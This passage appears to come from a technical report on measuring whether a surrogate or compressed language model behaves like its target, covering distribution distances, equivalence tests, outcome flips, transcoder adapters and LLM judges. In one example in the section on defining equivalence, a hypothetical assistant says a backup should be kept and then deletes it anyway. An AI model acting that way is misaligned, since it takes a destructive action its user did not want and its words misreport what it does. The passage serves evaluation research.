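The embedding model largely determines which texts are clustered together. Pimentel and colleagues found that shuffling sentences noticeably changed which cluster a text fell into, but removing every "a" and "the" had little effect. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports that MAUVE penalised missing articles heavily when it used embeddings from the ELECTRA model. Some versions of MAUVE did not penalise texts that had been cut short.

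Embedding models' length limits matter even more for rollouts. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), which covers synthetic text generation, lists five common embedding models that by default use only the first 75 to 256 tokens. A surrogate's error at token 400 would not affect these embeddings. Weaker embedding models also gave the same synthetic text higher MAUVE scores.

Researchers can test an embedding on changes they care about before relying on it. They might turn some of the target's refusals into compliance, cut other rollouts short, and check that the score changes. They can embed long rollouts in blocks that fit the embedding model's length limit.

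### Training a classifier to tell the models apart

Researchers can also train a classifier to guess which model wrote a rollout and test it on rollouts it hasn't seen, which avoids having to choose a kernel or an embedding. If each model wrote half of the rollouts, the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2. An accuracy of 80% therefore implies a total variation of at least 0.6, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distributions match, because the classifier may be too weak or have too little training data.

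Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE ranked generators in much the same order as trained classifiers did, with correlations of 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories, but they had to train a separate classifier for every setting. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers needed very many queries and failed to detect quantized models.

High accuracy may also come from a trivial difference, such as the missing space in the Mistral example. Researchers should read the rollouts the classifier is most confident about before deciding that the difference matters.

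### Why a test of equality says little about a surrogate

Testing for equality makes sense when checking a hosting company, because the company may well be running exactly the model it advertises. Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights.

Researchers know before testing that a surrogate doesn't match its target exactly, so rejecting equality only confirms this. If the test fails to reject equality, the sample may just have been too small.

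The number of completions sampled per prompt can strongly affect whether a test detects a difference between two models. When Gao and colleagues compared Llama-3 8B with its 8-bit copy, character by character, the test rejected equality 30% of the time with 10 completions per prompt and 96% of the time with 50.

P-values can't rank surrogates unless the tests had equal power. A poor surrogate tested on 50 rollouts could easily get a higher p-value than a good one tested on 5,000.

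### A scale of known changes

A more useful result is an estimate of the distance itself, with an interval around it. Researchers can interpret the estimate by comparing it with the same distance measured for changes they already understand.

Gao and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.03 between Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and the published weights. The MMD between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model from a different company, was also 0.03.

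For a surrogate, the evaluator can compare the target with:

- itself, using new seeds
- a copy with 8-bit weights
- a copy with 4-bit weights
- another checkpoint, such as a version from earlier in training.

The first of these is the self-agreement baseline, and the other comparisons should use the same set-up. To compute the interval, the evaluator can resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's completions together. Resampling individual completions would duplicate some texts within a set, and each duplicate would count as a perfect match and inflate the MMD.

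The results might look like this, with imaginary numbers:

| Compared with the target | Estimated MMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target, new seeds | 0.000 | −0.001 to 0.001 |
| 8-bit copy | 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Surrogate | 0.009 | 0.006 to 0.012 |
| 4-bit copy | 0.011 | 0.008 to 0.014 |
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.030 | 0.025 to 0.035 |

This surrogate is clearly further from the target than the 8-bit copy is, and closer than the earlier checkpoint. If the tolerance was 0.015, the surrogate passes, because the whole interval lies below it. At a tolerance of 0.010, the result is undecided and the evaluator needs more data. This is a form of equivalence testing, in which a small sample makes it harder to pass.

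MMD is a squared distance, so it overstates relative differences between distributions. With the Hamming kernel, an MMD four times as large means that token frequencies differ by about twice as much.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance in a similar way. The evaluator makes a small change to the reference model, such as raising the temperature by 0.1, and treats any difference larger than the effect of that change as real. Choosing the change takes judgement. For one Qwen model, they found that switching to another standard program for running it had about as much effect as storing its intermediate results in 8 bits. They decided this effect was too large to count as ordinary noise.

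Common alterations can badly damage a model. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the original Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of a set of programming problems and its 4-bit copy solved none. A surrogate could be closer to the target than that copy and still reproduce it poorly. The evaluator should therefore check how each altered copy performs before using it as a reference point, and should build a new scale for each target, since the same compression affects models differently.

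A single MMD, like an average KL divergence, can hide a large change in one behaviour. Across hosted and altered versions of two Llama models, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their programming scores differed. Measuring the distance separately for the prompts that matter most, such as those the target usually refuses, makes such a change easier to see.

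## Whether the surrogate succeeds at the same tasks

Many tasks have answers that a program can check, so an evaluator can compare two models' results and ignore their wording. Evaluators usually compare average scores, which can hide a lot of disagreement because models with the same score may solve different problems.

### Equal scores, different successes

Suppose a target and a surrogate each attempt the same 500 maths problems once.

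| | Surrogate solves | Surrogate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target solves | 348 | 52 | 400 |
| Target fails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 398 | 102 | 500 |

The target solves 80.0% of the problems and the surrogate solves 79.6%, but on 102 problems (20.4%) one succeeds and the other fails. This figure can't be inferred from the two averages, which are compatible with anything from 0.4% to 40.4% of outcomes differing. If the models' successes were unrelated, about 32% would differ.

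Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found this pattern in compressed models. They use "flips" to mean answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This report calls them "outcome flips" to avoid confusion with the flip rate, which counts changed tokens. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but five of the six schemes produced many outcome flips, up to 13.6%. Two schemes also tested on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, changed 12% to 30% of outcomes.

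Dutta and colleagues explain that gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so compression changes those more often. This offsets the fact that a wrong answer to a four-option question has only one way to become right. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of a large Llama 2 model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

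Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and compression changes 5% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. That changes 30 right answers and 60 wrong ones. If half of those 60 become right, accuracy stays the same. Moderate noise can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged, so near-equal scores are weak evidence that two models behave alike.

Outcome flips don't include cases where one wrong answer changes to another. Including these cases would have raised the MMLU figures by 43%. Someone who uses a surrogate to study the target's mistakes should count these cases too, by comparing the final answers and not just whether they are correct.

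A compressed model can have nearly the same accuracy as its original but answer different questions correctly. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from published results for individual questions. The median share of changed outcomes was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but 128 of those still had changed outcomes. In the most extreme case, a compressed model lost 34 right answers out of 198 questions and gained 34 others.

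Outcome flip rates on one benchmark don't reliably predict the rates on another. Dutta and colleagues generally saw fewer flips on easier tasks, but in Singh's data the median flip rate was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether two models differ in accuracy on the same items. It ignores the 398 problems that both models solved or both failed. If the models are equally accurate, each of the other 102 problems is as likely to favour one model as the other. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed 52 to 50. It is 0.92, so the test provides no evidence that the accuracies differ.

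The test measures only whether more of the changes went in one direction than the other. If the split had been 72 to 30, the outcome flip rate would still have been 20.4%, but the accuracies would have differed by 8.4 points and the p-value would have been below 0.0001.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided test to check whether a compressed model has lost accuracy. A surrogate needs a two-sided test, because solving more problems than the target is also a mismatch.

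Comparing the models item by item also gives a more precise estimate of the difference in accuracy. Let *b* be the number of problems that only the target solves, *c* the number that only the surrogate solves, and *n* the total. The standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

In the example this is 2.0 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems would give 2.5 points. The paired comparison helps more when the models' successes match more closely.

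### Testing for equivalence

As with the tests on generated text, a high p-value doesn't show that the models are equivalent. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the accuracies differ by at least the tolerance, and asks whether the data rule this out. The standard method uses two one-sided tests:

1. Test whether the target could be better than the surrogate by the tolerance or more.
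2. Test whether the surrogate could be better than the target by the tolerance or more.
3. Accept equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance. In the example, the interval is 0.4 ± 3.3 points, or from −2.9 to 3.7, so the surrogate passes at a tolerance of 5 points and fails at 3. At 3 points, the first test has a p-value of about 0.10. Failing means only that the results on 500 problems don't rule out a difference of 3 points, not that such a difference exists.

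A difference between two models can also be detectable but small enough for them to count as equivalent. In one of Kübler and colleagues' tests, on about 25,000 questions, compression lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, with a standard error of 0.19. The 90% interval, from about 0.5 to 1.1 points, is entirely above zero but well within a tolerance of 2 points.

Many comparisons establish neither equivalence nor a difference. Among 1,398 of Singh's comparisons, which involve older models, 4.9% established equivalence within 2 points and 26.5% established a difference. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None of these claims came with a numerical tolerance set in advance or with released results for individual questions on the relevant tasks.

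Passing the equivalence test does not show that the two models solve the same problems. The surrogate in the example passes with a tolerance of 5 points even though 102 outcomes changed. An evaluator interested in individual items needs a second tolerance for the outcome flip rate and should publish all four counts from the table.

Accuracy is also an unreliable way to choose between two surrogates with similar scores. Singh compared two 4-bit compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both adjust the weights using a small sample of text. On one maths benchmark, the two compressed models differed by 0.58 points in accuracy but had different outcomes on 17.7% of problems. Changing only the random sample of text reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Training a surrogate usually involves random choices too, so a small lead in one training run may not appear in another.

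The scoring program also affects measured accuracy. In a small test on one model, Singh changed the rule for extracting the final answer, and GSM8K accuracy on the same text rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. An evaluator should apply one rule to both models and read some of the failures, in case the surrogate solves problems but formats its answers differently.

### How many outcomes change anyway

The target model itself can get different items right on different runs. In the earlier comparison of number formats, rounding alone changed 19% of one small model's maths outcomes. Kübler and colleagues measured how outcomes changed for Llama-3.1 8B with greedy decoding, both under changes that should make no difference and under several kinds of compression.

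| Change to the model or set-up | Accuracy lost, in points | Outcomes changed | Evidence of lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up, run again | −0.02 | 1.3% | no |
| Different processor type | −0.14 | 2.7% | no |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.04 | 8.7% | no |
| 8-bit attention and stored values | 0.79 | 9.0% | yes |
| 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | yes |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same outcome flip rate, but only one of those models has clearly lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test accuracy instead of relying on flips. They add that flips have no principled null hypothesis, because harmless changes also cause them.

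That reasoning suits a company deciding whether to use a compressed model, since its customers may not mind which questions the model gets right. But if a surrogate solves different problems from the target, explanations of its successes may not apply to the target's. The self-agreement baseline is also useful for judging flips. In the table, 8-bit weights and activations changed 8.7% of outcomes, about 6 to 7 points more than the harmless changes did, so the compressed model behaved differently even though its accuracy held up.

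According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision-making model can shrink, Blagojevich and Sunderland already report flips this way. They state each compression effect as the excess over the flips caused by restarts, different batches and different inference engines.

### Comparing success rates when models sample

When a model samples its answers, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If it solves a problem with probability *p*, two independent attempts have different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when *p* is 0.5, and zero when the model always or never succeeds.

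The 102 changed outcomes in the example could therefore have different causes. Suppose the target always solves 300 of the problems and solves the other 200 half the time. Its average accuracy is 80%, and two of its runs would differ on about 100 problems, so the target's own randomness could account for the 102 changes. But if the target always solves the same 400 problems and never solves the other 100, its runs never differ, and all 102 changes come from the surrogate.

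Sampling can change as many outcomes as heavy compression does. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times at temperature 0.3 on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and about 20% of outcomes flipped each time. With greedy decoding, 4-bit weights changed 20.6% of outcomes on the same benchmark. The flips from sampling were concentrated in certain questions, and 5,604 questions had the same outcome in all ten runs.

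The solution is to run both models several times and compare their success rates on each item. Let *q* be the surrogate's success probability on an item that the target solves with probability *p*. One run of each model will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two models' self-disagreement rates leaves the squared difference in their success rates:

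*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)².

Suppose the target succeeds on an item with probability *p* = 0.8 and the surrogate with probability *q* = 0.5. A run of the target and a run of the surrogate then differ in outcome 50% of the time. Two runs of the target differ 32% of the time and two runs of the surrogate differ 50% of the time, an average of 41%. Subtracting this average from the 50% between models gives 0.09, which is (*p* − *q*)². An evaluator can estimate this squared difference from two or more runs of each model on each item, then average over items.

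Comparing only with the target's self-agreement baseline can miss a mismatch. Suppose the target solves every problem half the time, while the surrogate always solves half of them and never solves the others. Their success rates differ by 0.5 on every problem, yet the two models disagree on 50% of problems, as often as two runs of the target do. The formula gives 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 because the surrogate never disagrees with itself.

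The evaluator can still run the equivalence test on average accuracy. For each problem, the evaluator subtracts the surrogate's success rate from the target's, then computes the average difference and its standard error across problems. Ten attempts at one problem shouldn't count as ten problems, because they don't show how the models do on other problems.

### Transcoder adapters on reasoning tasks

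*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports benchmark results for an interpretable surrogate that generates answers thousands of tokens long. The surrogate's target is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on another model's transcripts to reason at length before answering. The researchers wanted to understand what this training had changed.

At each of the 28 layers, the surrogate uses the target's attention but the base model's MLP. A transcoder with 8,192 units runs alongside that MLP, and their outputs are added together:

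base MLP(*x*) + transcoder(*x*) ≈ target MLP(*x*).

Training updates only the transcoders and leaves the base MLPs fixed. It uses 50,000 reasoning transcripts written by a third model. The transcoders are rewarded for matching the target's next-token distributions and internal activations, and for working in hybrids that combine layers from the target and the surrogate. The researchers trained five versions, whose average number of active units per layer at each token ranged from 0.1 to 10.

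The surrogate keeps the base MLPs in their original, uninterpreted form and approximates only what fine-tuning changed. This is much easier than replacing whole MLPs, so good results here don't show that a full replacement model would do as well.

The comparison includes two weaker models and a stronger one. The weaker models are the base model and a hybrid that combines the target's attention with the base model's MLPs. The hybrid has no adapter, so it shows how much the attention contributes by itself. The stronger model is the hybrid with its MLPs retrained directly on the same task, with no requirement that they be interpretable.

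| Model | Top token differs from the target's | Answers cut off for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% | not reported |
| Hybrid | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Sparsest adapter | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Densest adapter | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Retrained MLPs | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Target | 0% | 0.2% |

The researchers measured the first column by teacher forcing on 5 million tokens generated by the target. For the second column, the models generated their own answers at temperature 0.7 to problems from three maths benchmarks and GPQA Diamond.

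The adapters' answers were about as long as the target's, ranging from around 4,000 tokens on the easiest maths benchmark to around 13,000 on the hardest. The hybrid's answers averaged about 1,200 tokens. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. If a base model scored 40% and its target 80%, an adapter that recovered 70% of the gain would score 68%. That is 12 points short of the target, so the adapter would fail a tolerance of 5 points despite its large improvement on the base model.

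The retrained MLPs fell short by a similar amount, so the researchers attribute the gap mainly to the training data, which was different from the target's and much smaller, rather than to the adapters' design. The recovery percentages also depend on how the base model was tested. Unlike the other models, it used greedy decoding and had worked examples in its prompt.

The token error rates would suggest very different results. At a constant flip rate of 9.2% to 13.6%, two greedy continuations would match for only about 6 to 10 tokens on average. Real flips cluster, so the true figure may be higher, but it would still be a tiny fraction of a 4,000-token answer. The surrogate can diverge this early and still succeed at the same tasks because, as in the earlier programming example, different wording can lead to the same result.

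The matching lengths depend partly on how the researchers handled repetition. When a short phrase filled more than a quarter of any 200-token window, they cut the answer off there before measuring its length. Otherwise, an answer stuck in a loop could have run to the limit of 32,768 tokens. On the hardest maths benchmark, they cut off 27% of answers from one of the sparser adapters and none from the target.

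Accuracy varied much less between adapters than these rates did. The researchers suspect that the loops occur mostly on problems that neither model would have solved anyway. If so, the loops would barely affect task scores, even though they are obvious to anyone reading the answers.

The scores are benchmark averages, so they don't show whether an adapter solves the same problems as the target. On two of the maths benchmarks, each model attempted every problem ten times, which would be enough to estimate its success rate on each problem.

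The researchers also checked whether a conclusion about the surrogate applied to the target. They found about 5,600 adapter units that were responsible for hesitation words such as "wait". Removing them more than halved the length of the surrogate's answers. Accuracy was unchanged on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth.

Suppressing the same units' effect in the target also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. The change made the target's text incoherent at full strength, so the researchers used half strength. This result is more direct evidence than a matching score because it tests the specific claim they drew from the surrogate, but the effect transferred only partially.

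### Matching scores takes less precision than matching distributions

Helcig and colleagues compressed the same models to meet two standards. A "task-lossless" copy keeps at least 99% of the original's average benchmark accuracy. A "distribution-lossless" copy meets the stricter standard described earlier, an expected acceptance rate of about 0.99. The table shows the average bits per weight each copy needed and the share of the original's accuracy it kept.

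| Model | Task-lossless copy | Distribution-lossless copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 bits, 100.3% | 5.70 bits, 99.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 bits, 99.6% | 4.98 bits, 100.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 bits, 99.1% | 5.19 bits, 99.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 bits, 99.1% | 6.55 bits, 99.9% |

Every model had a precision that preserved its benchmark scores but was too low to preserve its output distribution. For Qwen3-8B, the copy with the less faithful distribution even scored slightly higher than the more faithful one. Helcig and colleagues call benchmarks "a blunt instrument" for comparing copies this close to the original, because sampling noise is larger than the differences in their scores.

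On GSM8K, the task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B used 2.2% more reasoning tokens per problem than the original, while the distribution-lossless copy showed no increase. The difference is small, but a surrogate for studying how a model reasons should reproduce the amount of reasoning as well as the answers.

An average over benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them. A copy of Qwen3-8B with about 4 bits per weight kept 97.6% of the original's accuracy overall, but its score on a version of MMLU fell from 71.2% to 60.0%. Its scores on most other benchmarks barely changed. An evaluator should therefore set a tolerance for each benchmark that matters.

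### Competence and fidelity

A surrogate can match its target's scores because it has learned to imitate the target or because it has become good at the task in its own way. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) helps to separate the two by using "fidelity" for how well a distilled student model matches its teacher's predictions and "generalization" for how well the student does on new data.

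Stanton and colleagues trained a student image classifier to imitate a teacher with exactly the same architecture, so the student could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly. Instead, it made different predictions on many images and was more accurate than the teacher, which they point out was possible only because it failed to copy the teacher. When they gave the student more images to learn from, it agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell.

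Accuracy and faithfulness to the target don't always conflict. When the teacher was a group of three networks, whose combined predictions were more accurate than a single network's, training the student on more images improved its agreement with the teacher and slightly improved its accuracy. A surrogate that is weaker than its target can therefore become more competent and more faithful at the same time. Once it is as accurate as the target, further gains in accuracy can make it less faithful.

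Unrelated models also tend to agree more as they become more accurate. Suppose three unrelated classifiers are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, whereas the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second agrees with the third more often because it gets more answers right, not because it imitates the third better.

Stanton and colleagues test whether a student agrees with its teacher only through general competence by training a second student in the same way from an independent teacher. If both students agree equally often with the first teacher, general competence explains the agreement. The equivalent for a language model is to train a surrogate of a separately trained target, which takes a lot of compute. Comparing the target with an unrelated model of similar accuracy takes less. If that model has the same outcome as the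 target on 80% of the 500 problems, the surrogate's 79.6% agreement shows no special resemblance.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for the same separation in language models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smaller models' average performance by up to 10%. But on maths problems, they found no statistically significant correlation between a student's accuracy and how often its answers matched the teacher's. Accurate students didn't necessarily follow the teacher's reasoning either. This second finding is weaker evidence because they compared the reasoning using BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, which would be low for the same argument written in different words.

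A surrogate that succeeds where its target fails is a particular problem for anyone studying the target's failures. In the table of 500 problems, the target fails 100, and the surrogate solves 50 of those. Researchers can't use the surrogate to explain these 50 failures, because it doesn't make them. The surrogate also fails 52 problems that the target solves, so about half of its failures would lead researchers to look for weaknesses that the target didn't show.

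## Equivalence judged by another model

Many behaviours have no answer that a program can check. If a user asks for a password, the target might reply "I can't share that" and the surrogate "You'll have to ask the administrator". Most people would call this the same behaviour, but they can't read thousands of such pairs, so evaluators often use another language model, called the judge, to decide. A judge can count two replies as equivalent even when their tokens diverge. It also makes mistakes, which evaluators have to measure before they can trust its scores.

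### Defining equivalence

Two rollouts can be equivalent for one purpose and different for another. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to delete an old backup. The target replies, "No, it's the only copy", and leaves the backup alone. Three surrogates might each differ from it in one respect:

- One replies, "No, the law requires you to keep it", and leaves the backup alone. Its answer and action match the target's, but its reasoning doesn't.
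- Another replies, "No, it's the only copy", and deletes the backup anyway. Its answer and reasoning match, but its action doesn't.
- A third leaves the backup alone and tells the user that the choice is theirs. Its action matches, but its stance doesn't.

The evaluator has to choose a definition of equivalence that fits the conclusion they want to draw about the target, and the definition should say how much detail matters. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that answered a question about a launch date with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Their method counted these as different answers, although the exact day probably didn't matter.

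### A protocol for judging pairs

1. Write the definition as a question that someone could answer from the two texts alone, add some borderline examples, and set a tolerance.
2. For each prompt, generate two rollouts from the target with different seeds and one from the surrogate. Pair the target's first rollout with the surrogate's, and also with the target's second.
3. Remove anything that identifies the models, shuffle the pairs, and randomise which text comes first in each.
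4. Add pairs with planted differences, such as a target rollout and a copy in which the refusal has become compliance. Add some harmless rewordings too.
5. Have the judge record a label for each pair and a short reason that points to the deciding passage.
6. Have people label a random sample of the pairs without seeing the judge's labels.

The target–target pairs provide the self-agreement baseline. If the judge labels 88% of them equivalent and 85% of the target–surrogate pairs, the surrogate's shortfall is 3 points, not 15. The planted pairs are a quick check on the judge. If it misses half of the reversed refusals, its other labels aren't worth analysing.

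A judge's stated reasons help evaluators find systematic mistakes, even though they may not be what produced the label. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well assistants support users' control over their own lives. Its judge starts from ten points, deducts some for each fault on a lettered list, and explains the deductions. For example, an assistant loses seven points for giving away the full solution when a user asks for help learning something. A reader can see which fault lowered the score and check the text for it.

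Asking which of two answers is better doesn't measure whether they are equivalent. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), people compared two versions of a health adviser on 120 questions and had to choose the better answer each time. An even split in such a test could mean the answers are equivalent, or that they are very different but equally good.

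### Labelling rollouts one at a time

A judge can also read each rollout separately and assign a label such as "refuses" or "complies". The evaluator then compares how often each label occurs for the two models. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses such labels to record whether a response breaks a given rule. The judge never sees two rollouts together, so their order can't affect its labels, but this method misses any difference the labels don't cover.

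As with task scores, two models can have the same label rates even if most of their paired responses differ. For example, both models could refuse 50 of the same 100 prompts without refusing any of the same ones.

| How the models refuse | Refusal rates | Target–surrogate pairs that differ | Target–target pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target always refuses prompts 1–50, surrogate always refuses 51–100 | 50% and 50% | 100% | 0% |
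| Both refuse every prompt half the time | 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the surrogate refuses exactly the wrong requests, but the overall rates don't show this. In the second row, the models behave identically, and the differences between pairs come from sampling. The evaluator can tell these cases apart by comparing label rates for each prompt or by checking the target–target pairs.

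The outputs in a pair can also agree often when the two models behave a certain way at different rates. If the target refuses every prompt 90% of the time and the surrogate always refuses, 90% of target–surrogate pairs agree, compared with 82% of target–target pairs. The evaluator can correct for this as for task success, by adding surrogate–surrogate pairs.

### Clustering answers by meaning

A judge can also group answers without a list of labels. Farquhar and colleagues do this to compute semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning:

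1. Sample several answers. They used ten.
2. Ask a judge whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Then ask the same question in reverse.
3. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. A new answer only has to match one member of a cluster to join it.
4. Estimate each cluster's probability *p* from the probabilities of its answers, or from the share of answers it contains, and compute −Σ *p* ln *p*.

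Semantic entropy measures the spread of one model's answers, so two models can have equal values and still disagree. If the target answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "Lyon" 10% of the time, and the surrogate does the reverse, both have a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats. The evaluator can instead pool the two models' answers, cluster them, and compare the share of each model's answers in each cluster. The total variation distance here is 0.8.

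The results depend heavily on how well the judge recognises equivalent answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced the method, used a small model trained to detect entailment. On 300 hand-labelled answers, the model was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that such models score equivalent answers too low when the answers differ in length. Pairs like "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" had an average similarity score of only 0.29 out of 1. A general-purpose embedding model scored contradictory answers too high, with an average similarity of 0.91.

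If equivalence requires entailment in both directions, a surrogate that writes shorter answers than its target could seem to disagree with it. One remedy is to require entailment in only one direction, as *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) does for answers that differ only in extra information. This is risky when the extra information matters. "The password is in the vault, and it's 4417" entails "The password is in the vault", so the two replies would count as equivalent even though only the first leaks the password.

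Errors also add up across comparisons. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and if each verdict had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 45 would be right only about 10% of the time. The judge might match A with B and B with C but not A with C, and the clusters then depend on the order of the comparisons. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) therefore treats each verdict as a noisy link between two answers and looks for groups of answers with many links between them.

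Small samples miss some meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the count-based version of semantic entropy was too low on average with ten answers. By a standard estimate, if three of the ten answers each form their own cluster, the next answer has about a 30% chance of starting a new one. So when a meaning appears in only one model's sample, the other model may still produce it.

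Long rollouts need an extra step, because two biographies can state the same facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies into 150 factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and clustered new answers to those questions. An evaluator could use the same questions to compare a target with its surrogate. This would compare the facts in their rollouts, but not the order of actions or the structure of arguments.

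### Correcting for judge error

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and they push the score in opposite directions. Its sensitivity is the share of truly equivalent pairs that it labels equivalent, and its specificity is the share of truly different pairs that it labels different. If θ is the true share of equivalent pairs, the judge's observed share is

observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

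Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt from medical screening:

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge rates 85% of pairs as equivalent, and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, the corrected rate is 0.65/0.75, or about 87%. In 1,000 pairs, the judge would miss about 43 of the 867 equivalent ones and wrongly accept about 27 of the 133 different ones, so the mistakes nearly cancel.

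The judge's errors cancel out less when the surrogate is poor. If only 50% of pairs were equivalent, the same judge would label 57.5% equivalent. It overstates equivalence when the true figure is below 80% and understates it when the true figure is above 80%, so good and bad surrogates look more alike than they are.

The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge does better than chance. It also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the pairs under test as on the calibration pairs, which people have labelled. The share of equivalent pairs does not need to be the same in the two sets.

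Correcting the score makes it less precise, because the evaluator has to estimate the error rates too. Let *p* be the observed share in *n* judged pairs, *q*₁ the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ equivalent pairs, and *q*₀ the specificity measured on *m*₀ different pairs. The standard error is approximately

√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ ] / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

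The divisor is 0.75 in the example. If it were 0.3, the same uncertainty in the numerator would produce a standard error 2.5 times as large.

With 1,000 judged pairs and 100 calibration pairs of each kind, the 95% interval is 87% ± 5.9 points. Judging more pairs can't reduce the margin below about ±5.1 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Most of that uncertainty is in the sensitivity estimate, so labelling more equivalent pairs and fewer different ones would narrow the interval.

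An evaluator with 200 human labels could also use them directly. The next table compares the options for the same example. The last two rows are for the case where people label a random sample of target–surrogate pairs.

| Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw score, centred on the wrong value | ±2.2 points |
| Corrected score, 100 labels of each kind | ±5.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.7 points |
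| Human labels adjusted by the judge | ±3.6 points |

The human labels alone are more precise than the corrected score. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected score to be more precise than the human labels alone, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

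The last row uses a method called PPI++. It starts from the share of labelled pairs that people call equivalent and adjusts it using the judge's labels on the remaining pairs:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share on the other pairs − judge's share on the labelled pairs).

The weight λ minimises the variance, so the method relies less on a poor judge. Lee and colleagues warn that such estimators become biased if the share of equivalent pairs differs between the labelled pairs and the pairs under test. Labelling a random sample of the pairs under test avoids this bias. If the labels come from a separate collection, the earlier formula is safer, provided the judge has the same error rates on both sets.

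### Calibrating on the surrogate's text

A judge can have different error rates on different models' text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where a perfect judge would get 1 and one that guesses would get 0.

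The second model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points, still in the wrong direction, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put the second model ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference. Separate calibration avoided the worst error here but couldn't compensate for a judge that was barely better than guessing.

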